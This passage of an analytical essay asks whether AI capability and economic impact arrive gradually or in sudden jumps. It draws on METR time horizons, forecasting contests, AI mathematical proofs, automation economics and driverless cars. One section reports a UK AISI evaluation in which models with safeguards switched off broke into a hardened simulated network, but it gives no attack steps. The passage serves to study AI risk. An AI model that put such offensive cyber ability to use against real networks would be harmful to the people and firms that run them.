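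METR's data suggest that individual tasks often have thresholds. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average rises smoothly because different tasks become possible at different times. A firm that needs only one of those tasks may find that one model always fails at it and the next always succeeds.

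Different measures can also rank the same models differently. The forum user tdko noted in 2025 that METR had put Gemini 2.5 Pro's horizon at 39 minutes, compared with about 80 for Claude Opus 4. On Epoch AI's index, however, that version of Gemini scores nearly 3 points higher than Claude.

By 2026, METR's tasks had begun to be too easy to measure models' abilities reliably. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Even the larger set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January has few very long ones, and results have become more sensitive to how the data are analysed. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to a fifth, with less effect on older models. If the measure reaches its limit just as progress speeds up, the results could fail to show the change.

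Metaculus runs forecasting contests that compare the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals. In spring 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question. In summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another test.

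The ranking changed more dramatically in September 2026, when, according to AFP, AI systems took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before. A contest has a threshold at the point where one competitor overtakes another, so someone who followed only the winners would have missed most of the AI systems' progress.

### A network that no earlier model had broken into

A result published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December 2026 looks much more abrupt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest simulated company network, which has stronger security than its earlier ones and no planted way in. Both of OpenAI's Astra models compromised the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released that July, never did. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test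 in five hours* that the institute had expected its test to hold "for a lot longer".

The models had their safeguards switched off, and nobody was defending the network. Even so, their success rate rose from zero to 100% within a few months, which is as close to a sudden jump as any AI test has come.

The number of runs was small. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 12 successes out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated fault. A model with an 80 per cent success rate has about a 7 per cent chance of completing 12 runs in a row. If the success rate were 10 per cent, the chance of 12 failures in a row would be about 28 per cent. So the true success rate could have risen from 10 to 80 per cent, which is still a very large change.

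Other tests allow partial success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a company that tests the security risks of AI, compares the same two generations of models:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | None solved | None solved |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

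The underlying ability therefore rose quickly, and success rates at least doubled at every level that either model could manage. But GPT-5.6 Sol already had some of this ability, and GPT-6 Astra was still far from perfect, so the single network made the difference between them look greater than it was.

An earlier test followed the same pattern. AISI had built a simulated attack with 32 steps, and in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The success rate rose from zero to 30%, while the average number of steps completed rose by about a third.

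Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI also measures the length of security tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025, the institute thought this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and later models exceeded that pace. These figures gave good reason to expect a model to pass a hard test soon, but even the people who produced them did not expect a model to pass this one when it did. Predicting when a model will pass a particular test requires knowing the test's difficulty as well as the trend in average ability.

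### The proofs of autumn 2026

Mathematics has some of the purest all-or-nothing tasks, because a proof fails if it has even one irreparable gap. In autumn 2026, AI solved several problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with the help of AI, followed in November. In December, as GeekRadar reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

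Progress toward one of the November results can be measured by a number, ω. Multiplying two large tables of numbers, each with n rows and n columns, takes about n^ω operations. The school method has ω = 3. Volker Strassen found a faster method in 1969, and by 2024 researchers had lowered ω to about 2.371. OpenAI's model then found a method with ω = 9/4, or 2.25, and proved that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier described in November 2026.

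That is a drop of 0.12, or about 11 years of progress at the average pace since 1969. But almost all of the earlier improvement came before 1990, and at the pace since then, the drop represents about a thousand years of progress. As with the *Great Eastern*, the size of the jump depends on which past period is used as the trend.

Either way, this is a jump in what mathematicians know, but AI's ability may not have jumped with it. A small improvement can make a model just good enough to solve a problem, and the record then moves all the way to the answer. The record also doesn't measure usefulness, since earlier methods with a low ω were faster only for tables far larger than anyone uses.

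Slightly worse versions did come first in some cases. On 6 October OpenAI published a way to compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, in very slightly fewer steps than the standard method's n log n. On 24 November it published the minimum for the usual theoretical model, about n√(log n) steps. Christiano's rule therefore held, but the better version came only seven weeks later, the kind of short gap Yudkowsky had warned about.

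Counting only famous problems makes progress look more sudden than it is. If AI's ability rises steadily through thousands of open questions, it will answer many obscure ones before it reaches any famous ones, and then it may solve several of those close together. The hundreds of lesser results released in October fit this account, as does the fact that P versus NP, one of the most famous problems, was still open at the beginning of December. But nobody had a ranking of open problems by their difficulty for AI that could have been used to forecast the autumn's results.

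### The olympiad forecasts

In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question on which their views implied different forecasts, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 per cent chance that an AI would be able to win gold by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave 8 per cent. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. He recorded the forecasts in a post called *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

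In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI had scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the minimum for a gold medal that year. Both systems solved five of the six problems and failed the last and hardest. Yudkowsky's forecast of gold was therefore better than Christiano's. The event Christiano considered less likely than gold, an AI solving the hardest problem, did not happen.

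Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result doubles the odds in his favour. Someone who had thought the two equally reliable on such questions should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, while someone who had favoured Christiano by four to one should still favour him, but by two to one. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by only about 10 per cent, because both men had expected that result.

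Even this overstates how much the outcome bears on abrupt arrival, because the forecasts were about when AI would reach a certain level, and progress can be faster than expected without a jump. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, one short of gold, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language for them, and some solutions took up to three days. The systems of 2025 read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the contest's time limits. A slower, more awkward version had thus come a year earlier, much as Christiano's argument implies.

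The result is better evidence that Christiano underestimated the pace of progress. A gold medal falls far short of the radical change by 2025 that he said would undermine his wider forecast, but it suggests that his timetable might be too slow.

### What outsiders can see

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that companies have chosen to release or show. A company knows about its newest models before the public does. If the delay between training and release were constant, the public would see the same curve of progress as the company, only later. When the delay changes, progress looks abrupt from outside.

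Suppose a company's best model improves steadily by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and the company normally releases each improvement after three months. If it releases nothing for six months and then returns to its usual three-month delay, the public sees no progress for half a year and then a gain of 7 points at once. That gain would be larger than any step between successive record-holders since reasoning models appeared, even though progress inside the company had remained steady.

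Astra shows how this can happen for safety reasons. In August 2026, about a month after releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity ability. A model at that level could, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets without human help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the company delayed the release. AISI's result in December was therefore less surprising to anyone who had read the August announcement.

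Releasing results in batches has a similar effect. OpenAI must have accumulated its hundreds of mathematical results over some period, but it released them in one day. Some of the most striking results also come from models that outsiders can't use. The OpenAI system that won olympiad gold in 2025 was experimental, and the company said it would not release anything as good at mathematics for several months.

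A model can also improve after its release. The Google DeepMind researchers who objected to smooth measures note that better tools and instructions may get better results from a model than the standard tests did, and that a company chooses when to introduce them. In an early example, Wei and his colleagues found that asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step did not help with mathematical word problems until models reached about 100 billion parameters. Anyone who discovered this technique while using a large enough model would have seen it improve immediately, without new training.

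Public measurements are also delayed. METR publishes a model's time horizon only after the model is public, and Metavert found in October 2026 that METR had not updated its list since May. The best-known measure of what AI agents can do therefore had no results for several of the year's most capable models.

Outside evaluators with access to a company's unreleased models can narrow the gap. In October 2026, METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving on the company's version of Epoch AI's index. As Globaia explains, METR's figure was higher than the one Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer models the public had not seen. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal.

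## What partly capable AI is worth, and whether it leaves time to adapt

Outsiders can see what customers pay for the AI models on sale, though they can't see everything AI companies have in their laboratories. If AI were worth little until it could do nearly everything people do, customers would be paying little for it now.

### What customers pay

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the company's securities filing, as reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its models still fail at much of the work people do, so these sales show that AI, unlike a bridge, has value before it is finished.

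Revenue is only a rough measure of usefulness. It can understate usefulness, because a customer who pays $10 and saves $100 adds only $10 to the total, and competition pushes prices down. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue can also overstate usefulness, because some customers are still experimenting and one company's sales can grow at a rival's expense. Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, doesn't show that its product is useless to buyers.

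Demirer and colleagues support the sales figures with several studies of particular tasks in which AI tools made people more productive. Economists disagree about the effect on the whole economy. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) mentions two forecasts for the coming decade. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of his data choices, expect 0.7. Over ten years, those rates would raise productivity by about 1 per cent and 7 per cent respectively.

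Anthropic earns $17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of world output. AI's value could still rise much more steeply as its capabilities improve. Aeroplanes were useful for years before one could cross the Atlantic non-stop, and no one could have predicted from their earlier sales when that would happen.

### Growth that stays small until late

AI could also transform the economy suddenly without a threshold. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest. If the AI-driven part grows much faster, it barely shows in the total until shortly before it dominates.

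Suppose AI's output equals 0.1 per cent of the rest of the economy's and triples every year. After four years it is 8 per cent, which a statistician could still mistake for an ordinary boom. After seven years it is more than twice the rest of the economy's. Each year's AI is a third as valuable as the next year's, so a useful but worse version always comes first. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 per cent in its latest quarter, which would multiply it by 4.7 a year if it continued. At that rate, AI's output would pass the same point in about five years instead of seven. One company's sales are unlikely to keep growing that fast, and the calculation assumes that AI's work simply adds to people's.

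In what is evidently his reply to the post, Christiano says the biggest question is probably how large AI revenue will get before the transformation. If it reached tens of trillions of dollars a year, he thinks the takeoff would very likely count as slow by his doubling test. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether the takeoff counted as slow would depend on how investors valued AI's future. Anthropic's sales are still in that lower range. He also raises his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent, mostly in futures close to the borderline.

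### The work left to people

As in AI research, a further threshold could appear in other jobs as people drop out of the work. If machines do a share a of the work in negligible time, output rises by a factor of

1/(1 − a).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. The last column of the table shows what happens if a person must check the machine's work and needs a tenth as long to check it as to do it:

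| Share of work done by machines | Output with no checking | Output with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 3.6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times |
| 100% | No limit from people's time | 10 times |

If nobody checks the machine's work, raising its share from 90 to 99 per cent increases output far more than all the earlier progress did. Checking limits output to ten times the original level. A firm whose machine already does 99 per cent of the work would go from about 9 times the original output to 100 times if it stopped checking. A small gain in reliability could lead the firm to stop, and the resulting jump in output would be a threshold effect.

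How suddenly output rises depends on how the human share of the work shrinks. If machines take over another tenth of the original work each year, output doubles in the year they go from 80 to 90 per cent, and in the following year human work no longer limits output. If the human share instead halves every year, output grows at a steady rate, doubling every year.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks, which makes it hard to imagine full automation without explosive growth. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, find that the last stage of automation may be slow. In their model, AI learns from data, and the share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power of time. For example, if that share were 10 per cent after ten years and 5 per cent after twenty, output would take a decade to go from 10 to 20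 times its original level. Their model can still produce explosive growth once investment in machines responds.

The formula assumes that the job always needs the same tasks in the same proportions, though firms often invent new tasks when old ones become cheap. It also assumes that customers want all the extra output and that nobody brings in more people for the remaining work.

How much a team gains from partial automation depends heavily on whether its workers can change tasks. Suppose ten people on an assembly line each do a tenth of the work and together make one machine an hour. If robots take over nine of the ten stations, the line still makes one machine an hour, because the tenth person works no faster. Output rises tenfold only if the other nine workers learn the tenth job and have room to do it.

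### Weak links in the economy

Jones and Tonetti apply similar reasoning to whole economies. They call tasks "weak links" when plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can replace another. At σ = 0, tasks are as rigid as stations on the assembly line, and the gain is zero. At σ = 1/2 the equation becomes 1/(1 − s), and as σ approaches 1 the gain becomes infinite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's model of AI development uses a setting for bottlenecks that works out at about 0.67. Putting both values into the equation shows how much depends on the choice:

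| Share of costs automated | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly all software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 33% (roughly all mental work) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 7 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

At Jones and Tonetti's value, perfect automation of all mental work would raise output by a little under a fifth. This seems very low, partly because it assumes that displaced office workers do nothing afterwards. If they could all move into the remaining work and be as productive as the people already doing it, the gain could be as much as 80 per cent. Accountants would need time to retrain as electricians, so the smaller figure is more realistic at first and the larger one later.

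Jones and Tonetti's history of automation supports gradual change. By their estimate, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, at least 87 per cent of productivity growth since then would have been lost. Yet average American income grew at about 2 per cent a year throughout, as it had since 1870, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines did, a step they call "heroic".

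They then project that if machines keep improving at their usual pace, incomes in 2060 will be only 13 per cent above the old trend. They also model three long-run outcomes: machines eventually do everything, people keep 3 per cent of tasks for ever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. These futures end very differently, one of them in explosive growth, but their paths for economic output are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

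If all machines improved as fast as computers have, growth would pass 6 per cent a year by 2030 and approach 10 per cent by 2040. Income would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people. This scenario already overstates growth at its start in 2020, when it assumes 4.2 per cent, about twice the actual long-run rate.

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to consider, and so predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), attributes much of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. Neither camp can measure σ for a kind of automation that hasn't happened yet. Past data come from machines that did narrow tasks, and a machine that could do almost any task might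 get around bottlenecks that stopped earlier ones.

### Why the last task can matter most

Within a single job, bottlenecks can make partial automation look safer than it is. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains the model of Gans and Goldfarb, which builds on Kremer's theory that the qualities of tasks multiply. A worker has h hours for n tasks and achieves quality p per hour on each. If machines do k of the tasks at quality θ, output is

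θ^k × (p × h/(n − k))^(n − k).

Every task a machine takes over leaves the worker more time for the others. In a job with ten tasks, a machine could do one of them only 39 per cent as well as the worker did without reducing output, because she would use the time saved to do the other nine better.

The same effect protects the last task from automation. Once machines do nine of the ten, she spends all day on the tenth and, if quality rises in proportion to time, does it ten times as well as before. A machine only as good as she was before would then be a poor replacement, unless the saving on her wage made up for the loss. In practice, quality doesn't rise that much, since someone who spends ten hours on an email won't write one ten times better. But the general point seems right, and it explains how wages can rise while machines take over most of a job.

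Imas pointed out that a firm has much more reason to spend $10 million on automating a task if this removes the worker than if she would still be needed for nineteen other tasks. Firms may therefore wait until general-purpose tools can do nineteen of the twenty tasks, then pay to automate the last one. A reader of Imas's essay concluded that office workers will become more and more valuable, then suddenly lose that value.

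Learning can have a similar effect. *Workflows and Automation* considers jobs in which doing one task makes people better at another. For instance, reading routine scans may keep a doctor in practice for difficult ones. Automating only the routine scans would then add little, because she would still read some of them to stay in practice. Automating both kinds would add more, because she would no longer need the practice.

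There is some evidence that firms automate in clusters. Demirer and colleagues combined records of how people use AI with descriptions of the order of steps in business processes. AI did runs of neighbouring steps far more often than would happen by chance. It was also more likely to do a given kind of step when it did the steps next to it. Firms used AI for fewer of the steps that suited it when those steps were scattered through a process. These findings fit the theory but don't show how large or sudden the resulting gains are.

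### Driverless cars

Automating a taxi saves almost nothing on wages until the car no longer needs a driver on board. Suppose a driver costs $25 an hour and the car $15. If the car can drive itself 99 per cent of the time but needs a driver for the other 1 per cent, the taxi still costs $40 an hour. The driver can't do other work while waiting to take over, so the taxi doesn't get the hundredfold gain implied by the formula 1/(1 − a). If the car can run with nobody on board, and one remote helper on the same wage covers ten cars, the cost drops to $17.50 an hour.

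Cars that automate only part of driving have still been useful. Drivers have bought cruise control since the 1950s, and more recently systems that keep a car in its lane and a safe distance from the one ahead. These features made driving easier or safer, and they gave engineers decades of practice with sensors and controls. Private motorists benefit from them while still driving, but a taxi company saves very little because it still has to pay a driver.

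Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. An Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study covering about 50 million miles found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The crash rate was 76 per cent lower than for human drivers in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026).

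Waymo's own analysis counts only crashes that cause injury. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 841 fewer of these crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. That implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with more than 1,000 for human drivers. The institute's figures deserve more weight because it doesn't sell the cars.

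A driverless car can be safer than human drivers on average and still handle some situations badly. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo said nobody had been hurt, and its cars kept running on city streets.

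Driverless cars therefore have many thresholds, one for each kind of road and each regulator. The change might seem sudden to a passenger in Phoenix, but it has taken years nationally. Trucking may be different. Imas notes that about three million Americans drive trucks for a living and that long-haul work is mostly driving, so a truck that could manage its route alone would eliminate most of the job.

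### Davidson's three years

Open Philanthropy published Davidson's forecast in 2023. It concerns the share of mental work that AI could "readily" do, meaning that a firm would profit from switching to AI and could finish the switch within a year if it made that a priority.

He first estimated the gap in difficulty between doing 20 per cent of this work and doing all of it. His measure was effective computing, which counts better software as equivalent to more hardware. He guessed that full automation would need 10,000 times as much of it in training as 20 per cent would, though anything from 10 to 100 million times seemed plausible. He then asked how quickly developers would close the gap:

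| What the calculation includes | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| A 10,000-fold gap, with effective computing growing about threefold a year | 8 |
| A more careful account of investment and its bottlenecks | 12 |
| AI's help with research, chips and economic growth | 5 |
| Many random combinations of uncertain inputs, which shrink the typical gap to about 2,000-fold | 4 |
| The chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work | 3 |

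AI's help with its own development therefore cuts the time by more than half. The transition takes less than ten months in a tenth of the simulated futures and more than twelve years in another tenth. Davidson's personal range was wider, from about four months to twenty years, because the model leaves out sudden changes in method and delays in putting AI to use.

Some of the model's inputs are out of date. Davidson guessed that a rush of investment would start around 2034, and in 2023 Astral Codex Ten already called that too late. By autumn 2026, Anthropic alone had committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Earlier investment brings the forecast's dates forward, but it could also lengthen the transition. The model's transition is short partly because developers can rapidly increase the share of the world's chips they use for training. If they have already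 done much of this before AI reaches 20 per cent, they will have less room to increase that share afterwards.

It is hard to say how close that starting point is. Davidson put the value of automating 20 per cent of mental work at about $10 trillion a year, and Anthropic's yearly revenue is less than 1 per cent of that. But he defines that point by what AI could do if firms reorganised their work around it, and most haven't yet. The three years might begin, or even end, before the effects are obvious in economic statistics.

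### Whether people have adapted

In medicine, partial automation has so far gone much as its supporters hoped. Imas counts more than 870 radiology tools that American regulators have approved and reports that two-thirds of doctors use at least one AI tool, mainly to take notes or support a diagnosis. The tools handle routine work, and doctors spend more time on difficult cases and on patients.

Employment figures may miss changes like these. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a software engineer who uses AI for routine debugging and spends the time saved on more interesting work. Payroll records show the same person at the same salary, though the job has changed completely. Gans takes his title from a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent". That may happen if customers want much more of the product,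 but otherwise the firm needs fewer people.

Early versions of a technology help people adapt only if experience with them gives the right warning, and even rising wages could mislead. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker's pay can rise while machines take over all but the last of her tasks. If machines then take over that task too, she will have had the least reason to retrain in the years when she most needed to.

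The California case is encouraging on the legal side, because regulators had the power to stop the cars and used it before anyone was hurt. But the failures happened in public, involved a single company, and came after the cars had been on the state's roads for years. If an AI agent makes a similar mistake inside a firm's accounts, no one may see it, and many firms may be using the same model.

Safety testers have also learned from weaker systems, and have built harder tests as models passed the easier ones. But the new tests are quickly becoming too easy as well. Models defeated the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network much sooner than the institute had expected, and METR's longest tasks are now too short to measure the best models reliably. Even so, the practice has clearly been useful. OpenAI, for example, delayed a model when it could not rule out dangerous hacking ability.

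The main worry is that institutions may adapt more slowly than AI improves. The UK institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of security tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a rule that takes two years to write would come into force when models could handle tasks 34 times as long as when drafting began. Legislators could partly address this by writing rules that tighten automatically as models improve, but they would have to trust the measurements of that improvement.

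### Dangers of a gradual arrival

The bottlenecks that delay the benefits of AI may not delay the harm. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that when production depends on every link in a chain, an attacker needs to break only one. An AI that was superhuman at programming and mediocre at everything else might add little to the economy, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. An attacker can therefore gain a lot from improvements in AI that are worth little to most users. Defenders can use the same AI to find and repair weak points, but they have to do so before attackers exploit them.

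A long period of partial automation could also erode the skills of the people who supervise it. If doctors keep their skill by reading routine scans, a hospital that gives those scans to a machine will gradually have fewer people who can tell when the machine is wrong, even as its failures become rarer. Hospitals could prevent this by having doctors read some scans themselves, though they would then save less.

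People may also get used to each step. Astral Codex Ten jokes that even a three-year transition would give journalists time to write a few articles calling the fears overblown. Those articles would be correct about the AI that existed at the time. A sudden arrival would at least make it obvious to everyone that something had changed.

Finally, useful early versions pay for later ones. In Davidson's model, impressive systems attract investment, which pays for larger training runs. A company that has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing also needs the income from its next AI model. If tests on that model turned up something alarming, delaying it would cost far more than it would have a year earlier, when the company was earning $1.4 billion a quarter.
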